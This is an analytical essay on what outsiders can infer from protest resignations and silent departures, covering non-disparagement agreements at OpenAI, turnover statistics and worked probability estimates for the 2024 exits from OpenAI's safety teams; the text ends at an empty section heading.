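In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, Clark (2021) found more than a hundred "principled resignations" during Donald Trump's first term. She included any resignation with some indication that the official disagreed with something the administration had done or said. She found them through published lists of departures, news coverage, and searches of Google and Twitter. Fifty-five of the officials had worked full-time: 21 civil servants, 27 Trump appointees and 7 Obama appointees. Another 87 had held part-time positions, mostly on advisory boards, and Obama or his appointees had chosen 59 of the 87.

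A business executive who leaves a presidential council still has a company to run, so the large number of part-timers among those who protested fits the idea that people protest more readily when they have little to lose. A simpler explanation is that many of them had been appointed by the previous president and had little sympathy with the new one.

The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) made a similar count in 2025, a few months into Trump's second term. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* lists about 70 officials (72 in the detailed tally) from eight executive agencies and five independent ones. CREW counted people who had publicly resigned in protest after being asked to do something they believed was illegal or contrary to their oath of office. Twenty-one employees of the government's digital service resigned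 together in a joint letter, and if CREW's total includes all of them, they make up more than a quarter of it.

CREW calls this level of protest "without known precedent". Clark also had the impression that the number had risen, but she was not aware of any comprehensive list for earlier administrations. Earlier protests may look rare partly because nobody recorded them all.

Neither count gives a rate, because neither includes the number of comparable officials who left over the same period. If 720 had left, 72 protests would be 10% of departures, close to the 8.7% that Weisband and Franck found, but if 72,000 had left, they would be only 0.1%. The definitions also differ, since Clark accepted almost any sign of disagreement, while CREW required a clash over law or duty. So the recent totals cannot show whether American officials have become more willing to protest or have just had more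 to protest about.

Late explanations also change the count of protest resignations. Richard Barker stepped down as US attorney for eastern Washington in July 2025, after five months in office. The Revolving Door Project records that he told PBS in March 2026 that he had resigned after an investigation into protesters in Spokane, because he could not support the conspiracy charge his staff were preparing. Under the two-year limit that Weisband and Franck used, his quiet resignation could now count as a protest.

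Other cases fall between the categories. When Joseph Thompson and three other senior prosecutors in Minnesota resigned in January 2026, all four declined to discuss why. But people familiar with Thompson's decision told the *New York Times* that he had objected to pressure for a criminal investigation of a woman whose wife had just been killed by an immigration agent. To count his resignation as a protest, Weisband and Franck would have needed criticism they could attribute to Thompson himself. A researcher who accepts news reports as evidence might count it anyway.

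### Secrets, contracts and shares

Sometimes an employee cannot explain her objection without revealing something confidential, such as how the company tests a model or where its security is weak. She might then say openly that she can't go into detail, or criticize the company in general terms and take the specifics to a regulator. If the company later publishes the facts, she no longer has that reason to stay silent.

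Staff have reason to take confidentiality seriously. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, reports that OpenAI let go two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI. The three did not resign, and the dispute was about information, not public criticism. But their colleagues may well have concluded that even a careful conversation with specialists is risky. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

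A non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticize an organization, covers opinions as well as secrets. If such agreements are keeping people quiet, we would expect both blunt and tactful employees to fall silent when they leave the same company. They may refuse even to say whether they signed anything, and several may start talking soon after the company releases them from the agreements. If money is the reason, we would expect people with a lot to lose to stay silent longest, perhaps until they have sold their shares, and those who own few shares or have given them up to speak sooner.

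Departing OpenAI employees had both a contractual and a financial reason to stay silent. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the company's exit agreement. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, she wrote that it barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

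Under the secrecy clause, a former employee who had signed couldn't even explain why she was quiet. Several key people had just left, and outsiders wondered whether OpenAI had forced them out or they were protesting a dangerous project. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's remark that "speculation filled the void" because no former employee was talking. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, was an exception in that he had refused to sign, which put his equity at risk.

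Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. He also wrote that he had not known about the threat to equity and should have. Vox then obtained hundreds of company documents. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms, and that some employees had only a week to decide. His signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know, though he may not have read every clause.

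On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It removed the wording from its exit papers and released most former staff from their promise not to criticize it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for agreements in which the company had made the same promise in return. If OpenAI's statement was accurate, any silence it obtained came from a threat it had never carried out.

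After the release, most former employees could criticize OpenAI without breaking that promise. Some may have stayed cautious, since people who own shares in a private company often need its cooperation to sell them. Others had reasons for silence unrelated to any contract. The release therefore made continued silence somewhat more informative, but still not easy to interpret.

In November 2026, International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported that researchers feared such clauses in their contracts could stop them from warning about AI. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply the lifelong restriction to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new hires. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too. Even if a company never enforces a clause, a cautious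 person may still stay silent because they have only the company's word that it won't.

### Doubting that anyone would act

Employees who think their managers will never act may expect just as little from the public, but some still explain why they are leaving. Clark found officials who publicly said they resigned partly because staying was futile. Michael Salemi, a senior enforcement official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, wrote to his staff in December 2025 that he was leaving because he saw no way for the bureau to enforce the law effectively in future.

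Someone who doubts that speaking would help has no particular reason to refuse questions. She might publish nothing for a year and then talk at length to a reporter already investigating the subject, or to a legislative committee with the power to act. This would distinguish her from a person bound by contract to stay silent, who would refuse both. She should also be more willing to speak when others join her.

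Clark describes several groups that expected to have more effect by acting together. After Trump's remarks about the violence at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017, members of his Manufacturing Council began to resign one by one. Within days, a group of them decided that leaving together would have more effect. In 2004, the political leaders of the Justice Department threatened to resign together over a surveillance programme that the department considered illegal. President Bush changed the programme, so they didn't have to resign.

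If doubt is a common reason for silence, junior people who leave alone should be the quietest, and groups should be more likely to publish joint letters. But employers also find it harder to single out someone in a group, so people may sign a joint letter because they no longer feel powerless or because they no longer feel exposed.

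## Counting departures against normal turnover: OpenAI in 2024

To tell whether departures exceed normal turnover, an outsider needs to know how many people left, how many could have left, over what period, and the normal rate for comparable staff. The 2024 departures from OpenAI's safety work are a good example because a former employee published a count and others have since published data on turnover at AI developers.

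### Who left and what they said

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. Other staff prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That November the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days. The table covers the best-known departures over the following year or so.

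| When | Who | Work at OpenAI | Reasons given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | "No comment" at first; criticized OpenAI by August |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment researchers | Dismissed over alleged leaks |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
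| May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, superalignment co-lead | None beyond a friendly farewell and a mention of a new project |
| May | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, superalignment co-lead | Long disagreement with leaders over priorities |
| July | Jeffrey Wu | Safety researcher | None at first; criticized the plan to become a for-profit company in September |
| By August | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov | Safety researchers | None reported at the time |
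| August | John Schulman | Co-founder, alignment researcher | Wanted to concentrate on alignment at Anthropic; said OpenAI had supported such work |
| October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Wanted independence and freedom to publish |
| November | Rosie Campbell | AGI readiness policy researcher | Unsettled by changes at the company; thought she could do more from outside |
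| Late 2024, announced January 2025 | Steven Adler | Safety lead | Feared the pace of AI development and the race to AGI |

Leike gave the most detailed criticism at the time of leaving. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that his long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders had reached "a breaking point". He wanted the company to do far more work on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its secured computing power, and a team member told TechCrunch that the company often refused requests for a fraction of that. These claims can be checked against internal records of when the team requested computing power, how much it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

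Kokotajlo's complaint was broader. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company was "fairly close" to developing AGI but not ready to handle what that would involve. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what they could publish. The removal of three safety-minded board members after Altman's return "sort of sealed the deal" for him, though he had already been thinking of leaving. He admitted that he had no access to what went on in the boardroom.

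The other explanations vary widely. Schulman praised OpenAI's support for alignment research, so he explained his resignation but wasn't protesting. Brundage wrote that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI broke up his team as he left. Adler said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development, but in the post described in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he blamed a race in which even a responsible developer has to speed up because others may cut corners. Counting all of these departures as protests against OpenAI's safety record would be wrong about Schulman and would stretch what Adler wrote.

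### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He described a steady exodus during 2024 and said it had not been coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up", he said.

This is one former employee's estimate. Kokotajlo knew the people concerned and still had friends doing safety work at OpenAI, but he had left in April and was publicly criticizing the company. He gave round numbers and no list of names. He suspected that the others had left for the same reasons he had, but he could not speak for all of them.

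An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. In the reply as Goldman quotes it, the spokesperson neither disputed Kokotajlo's figures nor offered others. OpenAI could have settled the matter with its staff lists from January and August.

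Brundage, Campbell and Adler left after he spoke, so they are not among his 14.

### How many people normally leave an AI developer

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how many people were still at each company two years after joining. The last column of the table converts these figures to a yearly rate, assuming the same share of people leaves each year.

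| Company | Still there after two years | Leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | about 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | about 18% |
| Meta | 64% | about 20% |

OpenAI's 67% retention figure covers two years, so it does not mean that a third of its staff leave every year. If 18% leave in the first year and 18% of the remainder leave in the second, about 67% are still there.

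These rates are rough. They cover all kinds of employees, from researchers to sales staff, and people do not always update their profiles. They also describe new hires in their first two years, while some of OpenAI's safety staff had been there much longer. The period includes 2024, so the departures being examined slightly raised the rate they are compared against. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention at OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to assess because both companies were still fairly small and young.

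More recent data cover a better comparison group. In August 2026 the data company Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these workers for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

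Growth figures allow a rough conversion of hires per leaver into a turnover rate, which is needed because a company can have a high ratio simply by hiring fast. Zeki found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year since 2022. At that rate, 1,000 staff at the start of a year become 1,970 by the end. With 5.7 hires per leaver, the staff grows by 4.7 people for each departure, so a gain of 970 implies about 206 departures. That is 21% of the staff at the start of the year, or 14% of the average staff during it. The same calculation gives 4% to 7% for Anthropic. Both estimates combine a growth rate averaged over several years with a ratio from one year, but OpenAI's is close to the 18% from LinkedIn.

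SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* gives a lower ratio, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta hiring only two to three engineers for each one who leaves. At OpenAI's growth rate, a ratio of three would mean that about a third of average headcount leaves each year. That is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own retention figures, but it makes 33% a reasonable high estimate to test. None of these sources reports separate figures for safety researchers, whose normal turnover may be higher or lower than their colleagues'.

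### Working out the odds

Kokotajlo's count covers roughly the first eight months of 2024. If 20% of comparable staff leave each year, the share who stay for eight months is 0.8^(8/12), or about 86%. The other 14% would be about four people in a group of 30.

Kokotajlo estimated that 14 of the 30 people left. If each of the 30 had the same chance *p* of leaving, whatever the others did, the chance that exactly *k* of them left would be C(30, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(30 − *k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. Adding this up for every *k* from 14 to 30 gives the chance that 14 or more would leave by luck.

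| Normal turnover per year | Expected departures in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 3.7 | 1 in 219,000 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 33% | 7.0 | 1 in 226 |

Fourteen departures would be unusual even at the high estimate of normal turnover. Turnover would have to be about 42% a year for the chance of 14 or more departures to reach 1 in 20, and about 61% for 14 to be the expected number. The result is sensitive to Kokotajlo's rounding. If the number of people actually fell from 28 to 17, then 11 left, and at 20% annual turnover the chance of 11 or more departures is about 1 in 1,300.

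If normal turnover is 20% a year and people decide independently, a team of 30 will lose 14 or more people in eight months about once in 67,000 tries. This is the probability of so many departures if turnover was normal, not the probability that OpenAI's turnover was normal, and it doesn't show that a dispute over safety caused the departures. The calculation also assumes that someone chose the team and the period before knowing what would happen, but outsiders usually notice a team because people are leaving it. If journalists were watching 500 teams of 30, each with turnover of 33% a year, about two would lose 14 or more people in a given eight months by chance.

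### Why departures come in clusters

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that colleagues decide independently whether to leave. In *Turnover Contagion*, Felps, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a national hospitality company. They measured how firmly people's coworkers were tied to their jobs and how actively those coworkers were looking for new ones. Both helped explain who quit, even after the researchers accounted for other features of the person and the group. Someone who sees a coworker job hunting may start to wonder whether there are better jobs elsewhere. A later review, *The turnover contagion process*, cites abundant evidence that turnover leads to more turnover, but says researchers have not clearly defined the phenomenon.

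*Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (2025) reports that finance professionals in Hong Kong were 23% more likely than the baseline to leave when more than 30% of their immediate peers had left in the previous six months. The same relative increase would raise a safety researcher's chance of leaving in eight months to about 17% if it started at 14%. Imitation may not explain the whole increase, since peers often share an employer and its problems.

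Even a modest link between colleagues' decisions makes a large number of departures much more likely. Suppose that whenever one member of the team leaves, the chance that any given colleague also leaves rises from 14% to 22%, a correlation of about 0.1. With turnover of 20% a year, the average number of departures is still about four, but the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 40 under a standard model of linked decisions (the beta-binomial), compared with 1 in 67,000 for independent decisions. Nobody has measured this correlation at an AI developer, so 0.1 is only an illustration. It is stronger than imitation alone seems to be in the Hong Kong data, but colleagues' decisions can be linked in other ways too.

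One of these is a shared shock. *Reputation, Exposure, and Exit* (2026) models how company directors responded to the #MeToo movement. In the model, public pressure makes leaving more attractive to every director of an exposed company at once, so several may leave together without influencing one another. OpenAI's safety staff had all lived through Altman's firing and return a few weeks before the period began. Kokotajlo's remark about people "individually giving up" fits this pattern, since people can decide separately in response to the same events.

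A reorganization can have a similar effect. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024 and folded its work into other research. Researchers who had joined for that project then had to decide, within the same few weeks, whether to take a new assignment or find a new employer. Some might have left even if they thought the new structure was safe.

Leaders also take people with them. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, and former colleagues could then work for him again there. DeepMind had similar departures in 2026, with no obvious connection to safety. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, moved to Anthropic in June, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. In August the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to start a company.

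Rival developers were also hiring heavily. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. That ratio is hard to interpret because Anthropic presents itself as the more safety-minded company and also offered a chance to own shares before they rose in value, so a safety researcher might move for either reason or both. DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan in 2026 mentioned rivals' pay offers, the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

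Finally, employees' shares usually vest over several years. People hired within a few months of each other reach vesting dates at about the same time, and those who stayed for their shares may leave within weeks of receiving them. An outsider would need to know when each person joined to rule this out.

Safety could still have been the cause. A dispute over safety is itself a shared shock, and it could have set off every other mechanism, since Leike left over safety and his leaving gave his colleagues both a warning and somewhere to go. The count makes it unlikely that these 30 people decided independently at the normal rate, but it cannot show which cause they shared, because a reorganization or a recruiting drive could produce the same total. To distinguish these causes, an outsider has to look at when people left, where they went and what they said. For example, a recruiting drive should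 also draw staff from other research teams, while a dispute over safety should mostly affect the people working on safety.

### Errors that distort a count

A list of departures can make any large employer look as if it is collapsing when the list omits the total number of staff. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 during 2023. At 20% annual turnover, a company of 770 loses about 106 people in eight months, so 14 departures from the whole company would have been unusually few. The 14 departures in 2024 were remarkable because they came from a group of about 30 people.

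Leaving out the length of time causes the same problem. Nolan reports that 13 of the main AlphaFold paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind by August 2026 and describes these as heavy losses. That is 45%, almost the same share as the 47% in Kokotajlo's count, but it covers the five years since the paper appeared in 2021. At 12% a year, SignalFire's turnover figure for DeepMind, 13 or 14 of the 29 would be expected to leave in that time. DeepMind lost some very distinguished scientists, but the number who left was no higher than normal turnover would produce.

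The boundary of the team matters even more, especially when someone draws it after the departures. Lists that circulated in May 2024 disagreed about whether to include Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy and legal questions, and some observers added the departing heads of social impact and of non-profit strategy. Each addition lengthens the list of leavers, but few people also add the colleagues in similar jobs who stayed. Suppose Kokotajlo's 30 had left out another 30 people whose work was just as relevant to AGI safety, none of whom had left. The count would be 14 out of 60, and at 20% turnover the chance of at least that many departures would be about 31%.

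One of the May lists named seven safety researchers who had left in six months, including two whom OpenAI had dismissed, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Kokotajlo did not say whether his 14 included them. If they did, 12 people left by choice, and the chance of 12 or more leaving at 20% turnover is about 1 in 2,700. But SignalFire's rates include dismissals, because LinkedIn profiles show only that a job ended. A fair comparison should therefore remove dismissals from both the count and the normal rate. Dismissed employees may also have had objections. Aschenbrenner later linked his dismissal to a memo about the company's security that he had sent to the board.

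Internal transfers are harder for outsiders to spot. Goldman reports that after the superalignment team dissolved, some of the remaining staff moved to other teams where they could do similar work. In July OpenAI also moved Aleksander Madry out of a senior safety role, but he stayed at the company. Such moves may well weaken safety work, but turnover data do not count them because they are not exits. If two of Kokotajlo's 14 had only changed teams and two more were the dismissed researchers, then ten people resigned, and the chance of ten or more resignations under normal turnover becomes about 1 in 185.

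Kokotajlo's figures could mislead in either direction, depending on how he counted new hires. If three of the 16 people remaining in August had joined since January, 17 of the original group had gone, and the figures understate departures. If he was following only the original 30, the figures leave out any replacements. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees by October 2024, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but that total does not show how many of the newcomers worked on safety. To find out whether an unusual number of people left, an outsider would need to track everyone who was on the team in January and ignore later arrivals. Measuring how many people were still doing the work would require counting everyone doing it in January and again in August, regardless of team or start date.

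## Drawing conclusions from an unexplained departure

A count can show that an unusual number of people have left, but an outsider often knows only that one particular person left without explanation. She can still learn something from that departure, and how much depends on how likely someone would be to leave silently under each possible explanation.

A departure from an AI company's safety team could have any of three explanations. Staff may know of a specific danger that the company is hiding, such as a model that did something alarming in a test. They may have lost trust in their leaders' priorities without knowing of any such danger. Or they may have ordinary reasons, such as pay, family or a more interesting project elsewhere. Real cases can mix all three, but assuming that exactly one is true makes the arithmetic simpler.

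### One silent departure

Suppose an outsider initially assigns a probability of 5% to a hidden danger, 25% to lost trust and 70% to ordinary causes. She also estimates, under each explanation, how likely a given researcher is to leave within a year and how likely someone who leaves is to give no public reason. All the inputs in this table are invented. They are chosen so that people who know of a danger are the most likely to leave, and people with no complaint are the least likely to explain why they left.

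| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of leaving in a year | Chance that a leaver stays silent | Probability after one silent departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden danger | 5% | 50% | 60% | 8.5% |
| Lost trust | 25% | 35% | 70% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary causes | 70% | 15% | 95% | 56.7% |

To see where the last column comes from, suppose there are 1,000 companies with one safety researcher each. Fifty of the companies are hiding a danger, and 25 of their researchers leave during the year, 15 without saying why. At the 250 companies where staff have lost trust, about 88 researchers leave, 61 of them silently. Another 105 leave the remaining 700 companies, about 100 of them silently. Of the 176 researchers who leave silently, 15, or about 8.5%, worked at a company hiding a danger.

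The outsider should therefore be slightly more worried than she was, but ordinary causes are still the most likely explanation. The probability that lost trust explains the departure has risen by more percentage points than the probability that a hidden danger does.

The result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. If there is a hidden danger, a researcher is 3.3 times as likely to leave as she is if the causes are ordinary (50% against 15%). Once she has left, she is only 0.63 times as likely to stay silent (60% against 95%). Multiplying the two gives a ratio of 2.1 for a silent departure. A silent departure therefore raises the suspicion of a hidden danger, but by less than the departure alone would, because someone who knew of a danger would have had more reason to speak.

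Suppose a company makes everyone who leaves promise not to criticize it, and they all comply. Silence is then equally likely under all three explanations, so only the departure is evidence. Of the 1,000 researchers, about 218 leave, 25 of them from companies with a hidden danger, so a departure has an 11.5% chance of being from such a company. This is higher than 8.5% because silence is no longer evidence against a danger. A company that silences its former staff therefore looks worse than one whose former staff are free to speak but stay silent. After OpenAI released most former employees from such a promise, continued silence again became weak evidence against a hidden danger, at least from people who no longer feared for their shares.

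The starting probabilities matter even more. An outsider who initially gives a hidden danger a 1% probability, and adjusts the probability of ordinary causes to make up the difference, reaches only 1.8% after one silent departure. If she starts at 20%, she reaches 30%. Two people who agree about how employees behave can therefore draw different conclusions from the same resignation.

### Five departures and the people who stayed

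Suppose that five researchers, all bound by the contract, leave the same team in a year. Their departures may not be independent, but suppose we treat them as if they were. The chance that five particular people all leave is then 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3.1%, if there is a hidden danger. It is about 0.5% if they have lost trust and less than 0.01% if the causes are ordinary. Combined with the starting probabilities, these figures would raise the probability of a hidden danger from a low level to about 53%, making it the most probable explanation.

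One error in this calculation is that it leaves out everyone who stayed. If the team had 30 members, then 25 of them did not leave. Ordinary causes would remove four or five people from a team of 30 in a year, which is what happened, while lost trust would remove ten or eleven and a hidden danger fifteen. Adding the 25 who stayed makes ordinary causes about 97% likely and cuts the chance of a hidden danger to about 1 in 20,000. (These figures count only who left and who stayed. If silence counted too, at the rates in the table, the 53% would become 32% and the 97% would become 99%.)

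A staff list can't justify that much confidence. Like the first calculation, the second wrongly assumes that all 30 people decide independently. A share sale planned for the autumn could keep almost the whole team at work until then, whatever they think of the company. If only a few people have seen the alarming test result, the others have no reason to leave over it. In either case, 25 people staying is much less reassuring than 25 independent decisions to stay would be.

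A shared cause weakens the evidence from the leavers in the same way. If four researchers leave only because their team leader has left, the five departures provide no more evidence than the leader's alone, and the probability of a hidden danger falls back to 11.5%. The next table shows less extreme cases. It uses the same standard model of linked decisions under which 14 departures from OpenAI's safety staff looked less extraordinary, and assumes that the link is equally strong under all three explanations.

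| Link between colleagues' decisions | Hidden danger, counting only the five who left | Ordinary causes, counting the 25 who stayed as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 97% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 36% | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 22% | 68% |

As the link gets stronger, both results move back towards the starting probabilities. An outsider should therefore ask how many of the departures were separate decisions. Sutskever and Leike led the same team and announced their departures on the same day, and Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's was the last straw for Leike, so it would have been a mistake to count them as two independent signs of trouble.

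### How people read the silence in May 2024

Three messages from departing OpenAI staff that month gave outsiders very little information about why they had left. Saunders, who had left in February, posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the name William S. In *William S's Shortform*, he described his three years of research at the company and gave the date of his resignation. When readers asked what had prompted him to post, he answered "No comment", as he did in *William S's Quick takes* on another forum. On 14 May Sutskever wrote, in a farewell quoted by Goldman and Kahn, that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", and named Altman among the leaders who would do it. Leike announced his own departure within hours, writing "I resigned".

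Many people took Leike's two words as a sign of alarm. The next morning, Fortune (2024) called the departures worrying and asked whether OpenAI was gradually losing its safety team. A commenter in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a LessWrong thread from that week, assumed something bad must be happening inside the company, unless Leike had received a very good job offer. James Miller argued that Leike must have known how people would interpret a resignation without a courtesy such as "It was an honor", and had still left the courtesy out.

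Miller was right to look at the missing courtesy, which was more informative than the missing reasons. Many contented people give no reasons for leaving, but most of them say thank you, and no contract stopped Leike from being polite. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of people who leave for ordinary reasons would announce it without a kind word, against 40% of those who have lost trust or know of a danger. In the example with the contract, this lowers the probability of ordinary causes from 48% to 19% and raises that of lost trust from 40% to 63%. The probability of a hidden danger also rises, from 11.5% to 18%, but lost trust is still three and a half times as likely. An outsider could reasonably conclude that Leike was unhappy, but could not tell from two words whether he knew of a hidden danger.

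Other people found the silence reassuring. John David Pressman reasoned that if Leike would not break his agreement, he could not know of an imminent catastrophe. Pressman was still worried, at five or six out of ten, because he suspected that OpenAI no longer took basic research seriously. A commenter on Saunders's post argued similarly that people who kept to their agreements had probably fallen out over company politics, because they would have spoken up if they had expected AI to transform the world within a year.

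This argument works if the danger is near and obvious. Suppose that only 10% of people who knew of such a danger would keep quiet about it, instead of the 60% in the table. One silent departure would then reduce the probability of that danger from 5% to about 1.5%. The argument is much weaker for a danger that is uncertain or some years away, since few people would risk a fortune over a possibility. Even someone who was sure might hesitate. Miller thought that a lawsuit could use up time and money Leike might otherwise spend on making AI safer. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that a departing researcher might stay quiet to get a job at a more careful company, which would not want to hire a known whistleblower. So the silence was fair evidence against an emergency, but poor evidence against less certain or more distant dangers.

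Some readers thought the dispute was about resources. In the same thread, a commenter recalled reports that OpenAI had not been giving the superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and added a link to Leike's explanation when it appeared. This was the most successful of the three readings, but the commenter drew on earlier reporting about the company and relied little on Leike's silence, which would have looked the same if he had fallen out with Altman over something else.

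Readers of Saunders's post also drew one correct conclusion from silence alone. They noticed that several former employees would not say whether they had signed an agreement, and one commenter inferred that there must be an agreement that forbade them to mention it. Piper's report soon confirmed this. The inference was sound because a person who had signed nothing could have said so freely, so a refusal to answer was far more likely if the secrecy clause existed. Silence can be strong evidence when the question is narrow and an unconstrained person would happily answer it. Saunders's "No comment" was weaker evidence about why he had resigned, partly because the question was about why he was posting.

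Another commenter under the post argued that if the departures were only about office politics, the leavers would have said so, since they could see how anxious people were. An agreement not to criticize OpenAI left them free to reassure the public, but their silence is weaker evidence than the commenter suggested, because people who change jobs rarely comment publicly on the safety of their former employer's products.

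Sutskever had made such a statement, and readers disagreed about how far to trust it. In *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one person said that people who resign have reasons to be nice about each other. Another replied that he could have been nice without mentioning safety, and asked whether anyone really thought he was lying. Somebody suggested that "confident" might mean 95% sure of a good outcome, with a 5% chance that AI killed everyone. A commenter on Saunders's post pointed out that Sutskever might have had billions of dollars at stake in what he wrote when he left.

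Sutskever's warm farewell was only modest evidence that he was sincere. If he was, he would probably have written something like it. If he was worried but wanted to protect his shares or his former colleagues, he could have written something shorter and vaguer, so the sentence about safety was some evidence of sincerity, though it would have been stronger if he had had nothing to lose by voicing concerns.

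### Leike and Saunders explain themselves

Leike complained about priorities and computing power on Friday, three days after his two-word resignation announcement. He reported no secret danger. The following week, five people familiar with the team's work supported his account to Fortune (2024). They said the shortage of computing power had become worse after the fight between Altman and the board in November 2023.

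In April 2026, a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, gave more details. Four people who had worked on or closely with the superalignment team said it received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for products that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

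The 1% to 2% that the four people reported can't be compared directly with the 20% OpenAI had promised, because the two are shares of different totals. The promise was for 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, while the 1% to 2% was a share of all the computing power it had. If that total had doubled since July 2023, the promised amount would have been only 10% of it. The team would still have been getting far less than promised, unless OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power in the later years.

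The investigation also shows that Leike had objected before he left, so people who guessed in May 2024 that he had argued and lost were right. Besides complaining to Murati, he messaged Altman early in 2024 about a proposed chip company that was to raise trillions of dollars. Altman had told staff that the safety teams were "looped in", and Leike urged him not to give the false impression that they had approved the plan.

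Saunders began to speak in public that summer. In June he signed an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to criticize their employers over risks. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, reports that he told a podcast in July that he had not wanted to work for the "Titanic of AI". He gave his fullest account in September, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He accused the company of repeatedly putting product releases ahead of rigorous testing, and said that the superalignment team's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

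Most of this testimony is about lost trust, but one part is closer to a hidden danger. Saunders said that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, get around its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This was a specific and serious problem that the public hadn't known about, though it was different from what some people had imagined in May, when they asked whether OpenAI had built something frightening. A responsible engineer might have kept it to himself even without a contract, because describing a weakness before the company has repaired it helps thieves.

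One commenter under Saunders's post had guessed in May that there was no "smoking gun" for the contracts to hide, only many subtler problems that added up to a reason for leaving. That now looks right for Leike and is nearly right for Saunders. It also shows a weakness in the three invented explanations, since a researcher who has lost trust in her employer has often lost it because of particular things she has seen and cannot talk about.

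### Sutskever's testimony

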